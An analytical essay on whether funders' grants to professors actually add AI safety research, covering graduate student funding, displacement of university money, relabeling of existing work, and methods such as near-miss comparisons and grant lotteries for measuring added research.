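Myers's comparison of winners and losers is the best evidence that money itself matters. Everyone in it had been interested enough to apply. If interest alone were enough, the losers would have moved toward the call's topic as much as the winners, but they moved less. The comparison doesn't show how many applicants the call itself had persuaded, because it leaves out everyone who never applied.

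A grant can add safety research even when the professor was already convinced to do it. Suppose a newly convinced professor wants to spend $335,000 a year on safety but has only $100,000 that other funders haven't restricted to other work. The lab would do $100,000 of safety work a year without a grant and $335,000 with one, so the grant adds $235,000 a year. A professor with $335,000 of flexible money could have made the whole change without a grant.

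A grant might also help change what a professor thinks is important, through four years of reading about safety and talking with the funder. But a funder can pay for that reading and discussion without paying for four years of research. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their labs. The Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH* comes close by proposing substantial "field-shift" grants for established scientists who start work in entirely new areas. Liang's planning grant was a much smaller grant of this type.

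## Graduate students as the route by which grants act

A professor could take a safety grant and keep thinking about the same problems, but the grant money has to be spent, and in a machine learning lab it goes mostly to students. New PhD students have no research program to give up, so they avoid most of the cost of changing direction that Myers measured in established scientists. Students also have less freedom than the professor, because a student paid from a restricted grant has to work on what the grant is for.

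Open Philanthropy seems to have counted on its grants working through graduate students. It planned to decide whether to renew Percy Liang's award based partly on how well his program had brought students into the field. It thought the most likely reason not to renew would be that AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) did not suit Liang or his students. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,111,000 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley, and said the money would let him fund students.

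But students at universities like these rarely depend on one funder. Most would have found a stipend anyway, so a grant can pay for a student without increasing the number of students.

### Four effects and what each one replaces

The most obvious effect is that the lab admits one more student. That person would probably have done a PhD without the grant, because someone good enough for Liang's lab usually has offers from other strong labs. If they choose Stanford, their place elsewhere goes to another applicant, who gives up a place somewhere else, and so on until someone who would have been turned away starts a PhD. There are many such people. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* shows roughly one acceptance for every eight applications in 2025, although many people apply to several programs. The grant therefore adds a computing student somewhere, but it adds a safety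 student only if the person at Stanford would have studied something else at the other university.

A grant can also let a student already in the lab switch to safety research. Suppose a second-year student on a DARPA contract for robot vision becomes interested in reward hacking. The contract can't pay for that, but a safety grant can. Without the grant, the student would still have had a stipend but would have worked on robot vision, so the grant adds safety research even if the lab doesn't grow. If the student already had a fellowship that allowed any topic, the grant would not change what they work on.

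Some applicants already want to work on safety and may choose a lab because it has money for the subject. Many of these students would otherwise have gone to another lab that does safety research, such as one at Russell's center. In those cases the grant changes where they work, and counting them as successes overstates its effect. A grant adds more if nobody else would have supervised the topic, which was probably more common in 2017 than it is now.

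Students can also change their professor's views and one another's. Before crediting the grant with this, a funder has to ask whether the professor's views would have changed anyway, and whom the student would have influenced elsewhere. A student may change more minds as the only person worried about AI risk in an ordinary lab than as the fifth in a safety lab.

Suppose an award pays for four students for three years each:

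| Student | What they would have done without the grant | Safety student-years added |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the lab, paid from a company gift | Safety, in the same lab | 0 |
| Already in the lab, paid from a robotics grant | Robotics, in the same lab | 3 |
| New to the lab | Computer vision at another university | 3 |
| New to the lab | Safety at another university | 0 |

All four students write safety papers and thank the funder, but only six of their 12 student-years are new safety research. The lab has also grown by two students, but they aren't the two who account for the new safety research. The lab may grow further when the professor spends the company gift and the robotics money that the award has freed.

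This count leaves out any work done after the funding ends, but Open Philanthropy intended its pipeline to lead to careers. If the robotics student stays in safety for 20 years, that is more time than the award funded for all four students together. But a student who switched in 2017 might have switched by 2023 anyway, once much of the field was discussing the risks of AI. In that case, the grant would have added six years of safety work instead of 20.

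### What $335,000 a year buys

In the 2025–26 academic year, the median fellowship at American computer science departments paid $34,000 for nine months, according to the Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support*. A typical teaching assistant earned about $7,000 to $8,000 less. Students who work on a grant usually work through the summer too, so the lab needs 12 months of pay. A student near the top of the scale in Virginia Tech's *2025-26 Full-Time Graduate Monthly Stipend Compensation* (2025) earns about $37,000 to $39,000 over nine months, or $49,000 to $51,500 over the full year.

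Benefits, tuition, travel and overhead roughly double that, so the Texas budget reaches $100,000 a year and Michigan's about $110,000. The table shows how many students an award of $335,000 a year could support. The last column assumes that the professor also takes one month of summer pay, which costs $30,000 with benefits. Overhead at the Texas rate raises the $30,000 to about $47,500 on a sponsored grant.

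| Type of award | Yearly cost per student | Students, with no faculty pay | Students, with one month of faculty pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored grant, Texas costs | $100,000 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Sponsored grant, Michigan costs | $110,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Gift free of overhead, Texas costs | $67,000 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Liang's plan for about three students fits the first two rows but would leave little for computing power. At Texas prices, three students and a month of the professor's pay would already cost about $12,500 a year more than the award.

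Over four years, a sponsored grant of this size pays for about 10 to 13 student-years, or roughly two complete PhDs at the average length of five to six years. If three students start when the award does and take five and a half years each, the lab has to find another four and a half student-years of support, or about $450,000. The funder could benefit if the professor pays the students from flexible funds and they keep working on safety, because the grant would then have drawn other money into the subject. But if the only account with money left is for computer vision, a student may have to change topic late in the PhD.

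The 2015 competition's grants, at about $60,000 a year, could do much less to fund students. At Michigan's 2013 price of $70,000 a year, each would have covered about ten months of a student's annual cost. Open Philanthropy was surprised that the projects cost so little and planned to find out why. The organizers issued most of the three-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which some recipients said made it harder to plan hiring. A professor can't safely promise a new student five years of support from one-year grants. These awards were probably better suited to letting an existing student spend time on safety than to adding a new student.

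### Do universities withdraw their own support?

Universities pay for many PhD students themselves, through fellowships, teaching jobs and research posts. When an outside funder takes over a student's stipend, the university may simply save the money. Ehrenberg, Rees and Brewer (1993), in *How Would Universities Respond to Increased Federal Support for Graduate Students?*, tested this at about 200 American universities. They modeled the number of science and engineering students that each university supported from its own funds:

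I = a₀ + a₁X + a₂F + a₃A + v

I is the number of university-funded students, X is undergraduate demand, F is the number of scientific staff, and A is the number of students with outside funding. v covers everything else about a university that stays fixed, such as its wealth and prestige. If v were ignored, rich universities that attract many grants and also fund many students themselves would hide any displacement. Ehrenberg and colleagues removed v by comparing each university's figures for autumn 1983 with its figures for autumn 1984.

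An a₃ of 0 would mean that universities don't react to outside money, and −1 would mean that they support one fewer student for every student that outsiders fund. The estimate was about −0.22, so when outside funders supported 100 more students, universities supported 22 or 23 fewer. Money from companies and nonprofits, which would include a safety foundation's grants, had nearly the same effect as federal money.

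The estimated loss varied by type of university and by field, which matters for the early safety awards. It was about 40 students per 100 at large public research universities and somewhat under 30 at large private ones, though that gap could be chance. Smaller universities showed no clear loss. By field, the loss was 48 in the physical sciences, 20 in engineering and about 10 in the mathematical sciences, which probably included computing. The last figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

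Universities also moved students between kinds of support. When outsiders paid for 100 more research assistants, universities paid for about 20 fewer themselves, but for about 11 more teaching assistants and nine more fellows. So some of the university money that a safety grant frees may go to teaching assistants in other labs.

Counting students instead of dollars can overstate or understate how much a university cuts its own student support when federal money arrives. Ehrenberg and colleagues knew only each student's largest source of support. If a student with a $15,000 tuition waiver from the university then won a $16,000 federal fellowship, the student would no longer be counted as university-funded, even if the university kept paying the same amount. Michael McPherson, an economist who commented on the chapter, gave an example of the opposite error. A federal fellowship saves a university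 $15,000, and the university spends $5,000 of that on a student who would otherwise have had nothing and the rest on something unrelated to students. The number of university-funded students stays the same, but the university's spending on students falls by $10,000.

McPherson also thought the length of the funding would matter. He imagined that a dean who received new outside money would first spend it on existing students and save the university's own money, then gradually expand the program if the outside money kept coming. A four-year safety award may end before that expansion begins, so it could displace more university money than a permanent program would.

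Newer research is more encouraging about the total number of students. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* uses records of nearly all American science and engineering PhDs since 1950, and its results suggest that each additional government-supported student leads to roughly one additional PhD. This is compatible with the older result if universities save money at first and expand later, as McPherson expected. But government programs are large and often last for decades, so a single foundation award may not have the same effect.

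Neither result rules out displacement within a lab. If a professor moves a student from an NSF grant to a foundation grant, the student has outside support before and after, so Ehrenberg and colleagues would see no change. Universities also still fund many research assistants themselves and could withdraw that money. In 27 departments that reported to the Computing Research Association, university funds supported 53% of research assistants.

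### The papers that students write later

Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, used payroll records from 72 university campuses to find everyone who had worked on NIH-funded projects, then collected all their medical publications. Most studies of what a grant produces count only the papers that acknowledge it, but this one included papers unrelated to the grant. They tested whether each lab published more in the three years after its funding rose than it had before, and checked that the increase in publications hadn't started before the funding rose.

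An extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers, over half of them in the third year. Of those 0.8 papers, only about 0.12 acknowledged the lab's grants. The largest part of the increase came from papers without the principal investigator as an author. At those rates, $335,000 would lead to about 2.7 more papers, of which 0.4 would acknowledge the grant.

In the data, 60.2% of graduate students' papers appeared after the lab last paid the student, compared with 32.5% for faculty. If machine learning is similar, a funder who judges an award by what the lab has published when the money runs out will miss much of its students' later work.

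The result is less useful for a safety funder than for NIH, because Sattari and colleagues didn't check whether the later papers stayed on the grant's subject. NIH supports nearly every kind of medical research, so it still benefits if a student trained on one disease later studies another. A safety funder gains much less from a former student's papers on image generation.

The effect is also small compared with what the labs were already publishing. An extra $100,000 increased the average lab's funding by 28% but its number of papers by only about 3%. Part of the reason is that NIH paid for the equivalent of only 1.9 full-time jobs in the average lab, spread across 9.3 people, so other money supported much of their work. The labs that received more money were also not chosen at random, and NIH may have picked some that were about to become more productive anyway.

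In the medical labs, the largest increases in employment were among research staff and faculty, so the extra money did not go mainly to students. The early safety awards were more clearly meant for students. Postdocs in the medical labs began to publish more in the year before a grant arrived, which Sattari and colleagues tentatively attribute to professors using money from one project to hire for another.

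### A student at Mila

The best-known story of a student moving a professor toward safety is about David Krueger, who was a graduate student of Yoshua Bengio's at Mila. It comes from comments on a forum post, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*. One commenter had heard a rumor that Krueger was among the main people behind safety work there. Another confirmed it, writing that Krueger ran AI safety meetups at Mila and had "played a significant role" in getting Bengio more interested.

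This is an anecdote, and the same discussion offers another explanation. The original poster had found Bengio "pretty dismissive" of the issue three years earlier and thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Both explanations could be true, since someone who has heard a student's arguments may be more willing to listen at a conference.

If the story is right, it shows that students can influence a senior professor, but not that a grant caused that influence. Krueger was already at Mila and had influenced Bengio by the time people were discussing the award, so his influence may have helped bring about the grant. His influence was also limited, since Bengio's larger change of direction came only after ChatGPT's release.

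Krueger seems to have had his influence in a lab where few people worked on safety. A funder that looks for professors who already share its aims will mostly place students where less persuasion is needed, so paying for students who care about safety may be less likely to produce more cases like his.

### Supervision and the shortage of places

Every student also needs some of the professor's time. Liang planned to spend 20% of his research time on safety. If he had spent all of that supervising three students, each would have received about two hours of a 30-hour research week. A professor who already has ten students and adds three without working longer hours has 23% less time for each. Postdocs and senior students can take over some of the supervision, but they may know no more about safety than the new students.

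Departments are losing supervisors as well. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 90% of responding departments had lost at least one faculty member that year, though they also expected to hire more assistant professors. When a professor leaves, the students who remain often need another supervisor in the department.

American universities have also been admitting fewer PhD students. In 2025, 46,264 people began full-time doctoral programs in science, engineering and health, 9.9% fewer than the year before (周, 2026, *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*). The number of new students fell by 4.4% among citizens and permanent residents, and by 16.2% among those on temporary visas (Quinn, 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*). That second drop matters a great deal in computer science, where at least 64% of new PhD students come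 from abroad. Total doctoral enrollment still reached a record, because the larger classes of earlier years have not yet graduated.

New computer science enrollments fell by 15% in 2025 at the 63 departments that the Computing Research Association tracks over time. Applications rose by 88% from abroad and 44% domestically between 2022 and 2025, so the drop was not due to a lack of interest in the degree.

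The decline continued in 2026. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, report that 55 major research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for that autumn. They blame uncertain federal funding, because universities hesitate to promise five or six years of support when an agency might cancel the grant behind it. They work for the universities' association, which lobbies for federal research money, but the explanation is plausible. Lack of money in the current year can't be the whole reason, because median research spending at computing departments rose 16.1% in 2025, to $10.0 million, while new enrollments fell, according to the Computing Research Association.

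How these cuts affect a safety grant depends on how a university limits its places. Some universities now let departments admit new PhD students only if they already have the money to support them. There, a grant can create a place that would not have existed, so the usual objection that the student would have found other funding is much weaker. A university can instead fix the number of students. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Graduate School will limit enrollment* describes how tighter budgets led Yale to reduce its PhD numbers. If such a limit applies to every student, however funded, a new safety student takes a place from someone in another lab or department, and the grant changes what students study but not how many there are.

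The cuts may also make existing students easier to redirect to safety research. Miller and Smith describe PhD students who had to abandon their original thesis work and find new advisors after agencies terminated grants. Such students have to choose a new topic anyway. If a student would otherwise have left the university, supporting them on a safety grant adds a safety researcher without requiring a new PhD place.

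Professors also have less spare money. In *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*, Deng (2026) interviewed Bradley Moore, an oceanographer who covered delays in federal funding with royalties and discretionary money from companies. His team still shrank from 18 people to 12. Peter Stone, who heads the computing school at the University of Texas, told Deng that he still applies to NSF but increasingly seeks money from companies and foundations. A professor like Moore, whose flexible money is already covering gaps, may be unable to pay a safety student without the grant.

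### Competition from companies

AI companies recruit the same people, and a grant can't match their pay. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports an employer survey in which projected salaries for new computer science PhDs fell for a second straight year but were still above the $117,375 average for engineering PhDs. A fellowship at the median rate would pay about $45,000 a year. The companies that most want a well-known professor's students probably pay far more than the average employer. Some potential students therefore never start a PhD, and others leave before they finish.

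Among new computing PhDs with known jobs, 61.4% go to industry. For a funder that wants academic safety research, a graduate who takes a company job is a loss. One that wants more people working on safety anywhere still benefits if the graduate joins a company's safety team, but not if the graduate uses the same skills to build more capable models. Company safety teams also change the alternatives for students who already care about safety, some of whom could now work on it without a PhD or a grant.

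Companies have also begun to fund university students who work on AI safety. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*, Mace AI, a security company in Miami, is funding one doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's lab at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year. The student will work on the interpretability and safety of AI systems, especially agents.

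Agarwal's lab already studied these subjects, so the gift probably didn't change what a student there would work on, but it may have changed whether the lab could afford the student. The Cavalier Daily's *Federal funding uncertainty sparks fewer admissions to University doctoral programs* (2026) reports that Virginia's PhD programs are shrinking. The gift added a full year of safety research if the university would otherwise have cut this place, but it may have added very little if the student was already enrolled with other support. The company has an option to renew, but so far it has committed to only one year of a degree that usually takes five or six.

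## Evidence that could separate added research from work done anyway

In April 2017, about a year and a half into the projects from the 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy published a review of their progress and of which ones might have happened without the money. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants, so the review had to rely on impressions to judge this. Better tests exist, but each has its own weaknesses.

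### Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 competition

About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. If Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 paid for only these eight, they cost about $148,000 each. But Open Philanthropy thought the Future of Life Institute might have funded some of them anyway, by cutting the other winners' grants.

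Open Philanthropy also gave its impressions of several groups of projects from the whole competition:

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's impression |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to help the field grow | 4 | Particularly beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely that at least some would have happened anyway |
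| People and groups in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

These groups add up to 29, so at least eight of the 37 projects are in none of them.

Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, were already worried about advanced AI, so they might have done similar work anyway. The figure of eight is not a count of established professors. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, to protect the recipients' reputations, so it is unclear how many of the nine promising projects belonged to well-funded university labs.

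In the part of the review most directly relevant to professors, Open Philanthropy said it had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that only nominally addressed safety, from researchers who would then continue with work they had already planned. Open Philanthropy had read the applications and the first progress reports, but it didn't say how many projects had caused this concern about relabeling.

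The review also raised the possibility that the competition might have had a much larger effect by influencing government funding. Russell had argued for putting language like the competition's into an NSF call for proposals. An NSF program director had contacted him partly because of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, but Open Philanthropy wasn't sure the contact had anything to do with the competition. It also thought DARPA's program on explainable AI might be related to the interest and press around the competition, but had no specific evidence of this. The competition would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, which thought its own contribution to any such wider benefits was probably small.

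The evidence for all of this is thin. The first-year reports presumably came from the grantees, who had reason to sound positive. Open Philanthropy had looked only briefly at the policy projects, had not evaluated any of the groups in depth, and said it had low confidence in its judgments. It relied on the impressions of two staff members who had both helped with the competition. The review also did not follow the roughly 260 applicants who won nothing, whose later work could have shown what happens to a safety proposal without a grant.

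Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a similar review of its later awards to professors. An outside post, *brief analysis of op technical ai safety funding*, sorts its technical grants by size and type, but this doesn't show what any of them added. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It has also shortened its investigations, approving one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Moving faster may be justified if powerful AI is close, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may be, but it leaves less time to find out what a recipient would do without the grant.

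### Papers that thank the funder

The simplest test is to count the papers that acknowledge a grant. By the time of the 2017 review, the Future of Life Institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from its competition. This count can show that a lab worked on the subject, but not whether the lab would have written the same papers without the grant.

Acknowledgments are also a poor record of what a grant paid for. The University of Rochester tells its researchers to cite an NIH grant only if it directly supported the work and the work falls within the grant's scope. Many scientists are less strict. Times Higher Education's *Stop crediting us when we didn't fund you, NIH tells researchers* (2023) reports that the agency had made this request twice in three years. NIH had no data on how often researchers wrongly credited it, but some cases were obvious, such as a study of human participants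 that credited a grant that didn't allow human participants.

A survey of astronomers gives a rough idea of how often papers credit grants that didn't fund them. In *On the Reliability of Funding Acknowledgements as Research Data*, only 71.4% of the authors whose papers acknowledged an NSF grant said that NSF had funded the research, though some of the others may not have known which account paid for what. A professor who hopes for a renewal has even more reason to credit a grant that didn't fund the work. But counts of acknowledgements can also be too low, since most of the extra papers that Sattari and colleagues traced to NIH money didn't acknowledge the lab's grants.

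Payroll records are a better way to link papers to grants. Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018), in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, studied 240 professors with 1,544 grants at a small, highly selective American university. They credited a paper to a grant if the grant had paid a student or postdoc who wrote the paper with the professor, and the paper came out within about two years of the payment. A grant that was 10% larger produced about 4.3% more papers. But if the professor's other grants were 10% larger, that grant produced about 1.9% fewer papers.

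The second result suggests that counting a safety grant's papers could overstate how much research it added, because the professor has limited time and some of those papers may displace papers from the lab's other grants. A large new robotics grant may likewise draw the professor's attention away from safety. The results are preliminary and cover only public grants, and the method can't show whether the student would have written the same paper with different funding.

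### Asking applicants what they would do without the grant

A funder can ask its grantees whether they would have done the work anyway. Fast Grants, which gave scientists quick funding for COVID-19 research, surveyed its recipients afterward. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. Taken literally, these answers imply very high additionality.

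Some of these answers are easy to believe. A Yale team that developed a successful saliva test couldn't get money in time from its own school of public health, even though the university had an endowment of over $30 billion. But everyone surveyed had won a grant, probably felt grateful, and may have wanted another. They were also guessing what they would have done without the money.

A funder could get better evidence by asking every applicant, before the decision, whether they would drop the project without the grant, and later checking what the unsuccessful applicants did. Suppose 15 of 20 unsuccessful applicants had said they would drop the project, but only nine of those 15 had done so two years later, so their prediction was right 60% of the time. If eight of ten winners had also said they would drop their projects, the funder might apply the same rate and estimate that about five of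 the ten projects happened because of the grant.

Applicants will exaggerate if they think it helps them win. The funder can reduce this by keeping the answers from whoever decides, and by asking for details such as which students would do the work and which account would pay them. Even then, the estimate of added research could be too high for the winners. Their proposals may be stronger, so they may have had a better chance of finding other money than the applicants whose answers the funder could check.

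Open Philanthropy came close to this approach with Russell's center when it recorded a forecast of what the center's budget and reputation would be two years after the grant. It recorded no forecast of what Russell and his colleagues would do if it turned them down, so it could learn whether the center had met expectations, but not how much of the center's success was due to the grant.

Answers to hypothetical questions can also be useful in research on grants. Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors how they would respond to grants of different designs, and concluded that a grant's design affects who seeks it more than it affects what recipients then do. If that is right, comparing grantees with professors who never applied will mostly measure how the two groups already differed.

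### Comparing winners with applicants who just missed

A fairer comparison is between applicants just above the funding line and those just below it, because reviewers can't reliably tell the two groups apart. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian study which found that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost if different reviewers had scored them. It also describes a natural experiment at NIH, where stimulus money paid for 165 grants that had scored below the usual line. Those grants had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 grants from above the line.

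Suppose a funder counts the papers on safety from labs on each side of the line. The labs that won go from four a year to seven, and similar labs that lost go from four a year to six:

added papers = (7 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 1

Comparison with the other labs suggests that two of the three papers a year would have appeared anyway, and that the grant added one. The grant was $335,000 a year, so each added paper cost $335,000. A funder who credited the grant with all three would put the cost at about $112,000 each.

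This calculation assumes that both groups would have grown equally without the grant. The funder can check whether they were growing equally before the award. If the winners had gone from two papers to four in the preceding years while the losers stayed at four, the winners were already moving toward safety, and the grant may have added nothing. The comparison can also understate the grant's effect, because a well-known professor's award may make safety research more respectable and lead the losing labs to write more of it. The calculation would subtract that increase, even though establishing the field was one of Open Philanthropy's aims.

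A comparison of funded and rejected applicants also has to include the rejected applicants who never apply again. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* covers more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs. Among applicants near the funding cutoff who later applied again, those who were first rejected had a higher citation rate than those who were first funded. RoRI attributes this mainly to selection, because rejected applicants are more likely to try again if their research is going well. A safety funder that tracked only the rejected applicants who reapplied would introduce the same bias, and would probably underestimate how necessary its grants were.

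Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with their NIH applicants, since more of the near misses had left the system. They repeated the comparison after removing enough of the weakest winners to make up for the near misses who had left. This check is demanding because it assumes that everyone who left would have done badly. Following everyone is difficult even when the work is public. The paper on golden tickets looked at rejected submissions to a machine learning conference and could confirm later citations for only 69.8% of the eligible ones.

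Some of the unsuccessful labs will find safety money elsewhere. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists 2026 awards of $300,000 to $1 million for AI interpretability research from Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder. The comparison should include labs that win such awards, even though they are no longer unfunded, because if a lab can replace the grant that easily, the grant would have added little to it. To learn what the grant added to the field, the funder would also have to find out whom Schmidt Sciences would have supported instead.

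### How many labs it takes

The 2015 competition had a line of the right kind, and about eight projects crossed it when Open Philanthropy added its money. Suppose a researcher compared them with the eight best proposals that lost. By the usual standards, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With n labs in each group, the smallest effect that meets these standards is about:

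smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

With eight labs on each side, the formula gives 1.4, and a correction for small samples raises it to about 1.5.

If the standard deviation is three safety papers a year, the study could reliably detect only an effect of 4.5 papers or more. It would probably miss the single added paper in the example above. Detecting an effect that small would require about 140 labs in each group, far more than have ever received awards like Liang's.

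Accounting for each lab's earlier output makes smaller effects detectable. If a lab's output before the award has a correlation of 0.8 with its output afterward, the unexplained differences between labs shrink from three papers to 1.8. A comparison with eight labs in each group could then detect an effect of about 2.7 papers, and one with about 50 in each group could detect an effect of one paper. A finding of "no significant difference" from a handful of labs is therefore very weak evidence about whether the grants worked.

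Even this comparison isn't possible for most of the early awards to professors. Open Philanthropy chose Liang, Bengio and the others individually, so there is no list of professors who narrowly missed being funded. A researcher could look for similar professors whom Open Philanthropy didn't approach, but it chose the recipients partly because they seemed interested in safety, and that interest would be the hardest quality to match.

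### Lotteries among good proposals

A lottery removes the need to choose comparable labs. The funder draws lots among proposals that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so professors already interested in safety are no more likely to win the draw than the others. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have used lotteries. Many of them draw from every proposal above a minimum standard, so they can fund a weak proposal while rejecting a clearly better one. Limiting the draw to proposals near the funding cutoff mostly avoids this.

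New Zealand's grant lottery has produced the first randomized evidence on the effects of winning a grant. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 0.95 times as much as the losers, with a plausible range from 0.67 to 1.39. That range is compatible with a large loss, a large gain or no effect, and it includes the 7% gain that Jacob and Lefgren found at NIH. Philip Clarke, a coauthor of the study, calls the results inconclusive in a summary by HERC, a health economics center at Oxford.

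A study's outcome measure matters as well as its sample size. Barnett and colleagues counted all of a researcher's publications. If a safety grant led a professor to write three papers on safety instead of three on robotics, that total wouldn't change, even though the grant had done what the funder wanted. A lottery for safety grants would need readers to classify each paper by subject, preferably without knowing which labs had won.

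A safety funder would struggle to find enough labs for a randomised experiment. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* that a call with 100 applications and a 10% success rate yields only ten awards to study. The British Academy's small grants are better suited to an experiment. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports more than 1,100 applications in one round, and about 60% usually qualify for the draw, which gives roughly 660 people per round. However, the grants are small and do not go to machine learning labs.

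A lottery could also isolate the effect of the restriction itself. The funder would give some labs a restricted grant, some an unrestricted gift of the same size, and some nothing. For labs that already spend $100,000 a year on safety, the budget model predicts safety spending of $335,000 with the restricted grant but only $111,000 with the gift. If labs with gifts spent almost as much on safety as labs with restricted grants, the restriction would have little effect. This design would need still more labs, and a safety funder might not want to give money that labs would spend on robotics.

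### Comparing what the papers are about

If relabeling is common, the words in a lab's papers should change more than the research does. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a useful model from economics, examined how economists' papers changed after American agencies restricted words connected with gender, race and the environment. Use of the flagged words fell even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. Because economists can avoid a word and still study the subject, the analysis also classified papers by topic and separated those with a core question about gender, race or the environment from those that only touched on these subjects.

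A study of safety grants could count terms such as "safe" and "aligned" in titles and introductions, and separately compare the papers' questions and experiments with the lab's older work. If a lab's introductions use more safety terms after a grant but its experiments stay as close to its older work as before, the lab has probably changed only how it describes its work. The similarity measure that Myers used for medical papers could help if the researcher applied it only to the methods and results.

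Comparing the text of papers can still miss a real shift toward safety or suggest one that didn't happen. If a robotics lab asks a new safety question but uses the same arm, software and training method, its papers may look unchanged. Papers from a lab that switches from image models to language models will look very different, whether or not the lab has become more interested in safety. Much of machine learning made that switch after 2022, so the researcher would again need to compare the lab with similar labs that didn't get the grant. Experts reading a sample of papers with the titles and funders removed would catch many of these errors, but they also disagree about what counts as safety research.

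The text of a lab's papers doesn't help show whether a grant funded work the lab would have done anyway, because a lab that was already doing good safety research has no need to change its papers.

### Following the money and the students

Displacement should show up in a lab's payroll records, which list the fund that paid each student before and after the grant. A funder could ask for a list of the lab's other funding before the award, as Open Philanthropy did with Russell, and an updated list each year.

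The large datasets that economists use would miss much of this displacement. Tham's records leave out a university's own money and, because they cover sponsored projects, may also leave out gifts. A study using such records could therefore find no displacement in a lab where there had been a lot. To trace the missing money, the funder would need the professor's cooperation, and a professor who had moved money around might not want to cooperate.

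Even complete accounts would show only that the lab's spending changed. The funder would still have to compare the lab with others to judge whether the grant caused the change.

Student records are easier to collect, since theses are public and many graduates list their jobs online. The useful facts are how many students the lab has, how many write theses on safety, and what they do next. If the lab grew but produced no more safety theses, that would suggest the grant freed money for other subjects. More safety theses would suggest that the grant drew students into the field, unless the same students would have written them at another university.

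Job counts are especially easy to misread. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* mentions a training program that accepts 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. But people admitted through such a selective process were probably capable and committed already. If 60% of the applicants who just missed a place also found safety jobs, the program would have raised the share of its alumni in such jobs by about 20 percentage points. Similarly, a professor's students might have worked on safety even if they had joined another lab. A funder could ask students which other labs had accepted them and what they would have studied there, ideally in their first weeks, before they come to think of safety as their subject.

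These results also arrive late, since many theses and nearly all careers outlast a four-year award.

### Whether the work stops when the money does

If a lab's safety research stops when a grant ends, the grant was probably paying for it. If the research continues, the lab might have done it anyway, or the grant may have convinced the professor that it was worth doing. The funder can tell these apart only by looking at what the lab was doing before the grant. A lab that did the same amount of safety research before, during and after the grant probably didn't need the grant, unless it had lost other funding in the meantime. If a lab began safety research during the grant and carried on afterward, the grant may have changed its direction.

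The 2017 awards were due to end in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released and Bengio turned his research toward the dangers of AI. That leaves only a short period to see what the professors did without the money before safety became a much more prominent subject. Any safety research they published in 2023 could reflect the grant, the new interest or both.

Tham's study of late NIH renewals suggests comparing each lab with others at the same stage of an award, because spending on a typical grant already falls steadily in its final year. It also suggests that the number of people working in a lab is a better early measure than the number of papers, because Tham could detect no effect of late renewal on papers.

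Funders also don't end grants at random. If Open Philanthropy stopped funding labs where safety research was already fading, ending the grants would seem to have a larger effect than it did. If it renewed every successful award, nobody would see what those labs would do without the money. Choosing at random which successful awards to extend by a year would solve this, though students on the other awards would go without the extra year of funding.

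### What each explanation predicts

A grant can have several effects at once. A professor may relabel an existing project as safety work, use the freed money to hire a student, and become more interested in safety by working with that student. The table shows the pattern each effect would produce alone. "Recruitment" means that students take up safety while the professor's interests stay the same, and "redirection" means that the professor's interests change.

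| Test | Relabeling | Displacement | Student recruitment | Real redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that thank the funder | Many | Many | Some, often after the award | Many, after a delay |
| What applicants do if they lose | The same projects under their old names | The same safety projects on other money | Fewer students on safety | The professor stays with the old subject |
| Winners compared with near misses or lottery losers | More safety language, but no more safety research | Equal safety research; more research on other subjects | More safety papers led by students | More safety papers across the lab |
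| Text before and after | New titles and introductions, old experiments | Little change | New questions in some students' papers | New questions in the professor's papers too |
| The lab's other funding | Existing projects move to the safety account | Flexible money leaves safety for other subjects | Other money stays where it was | Other money moves toward safety |
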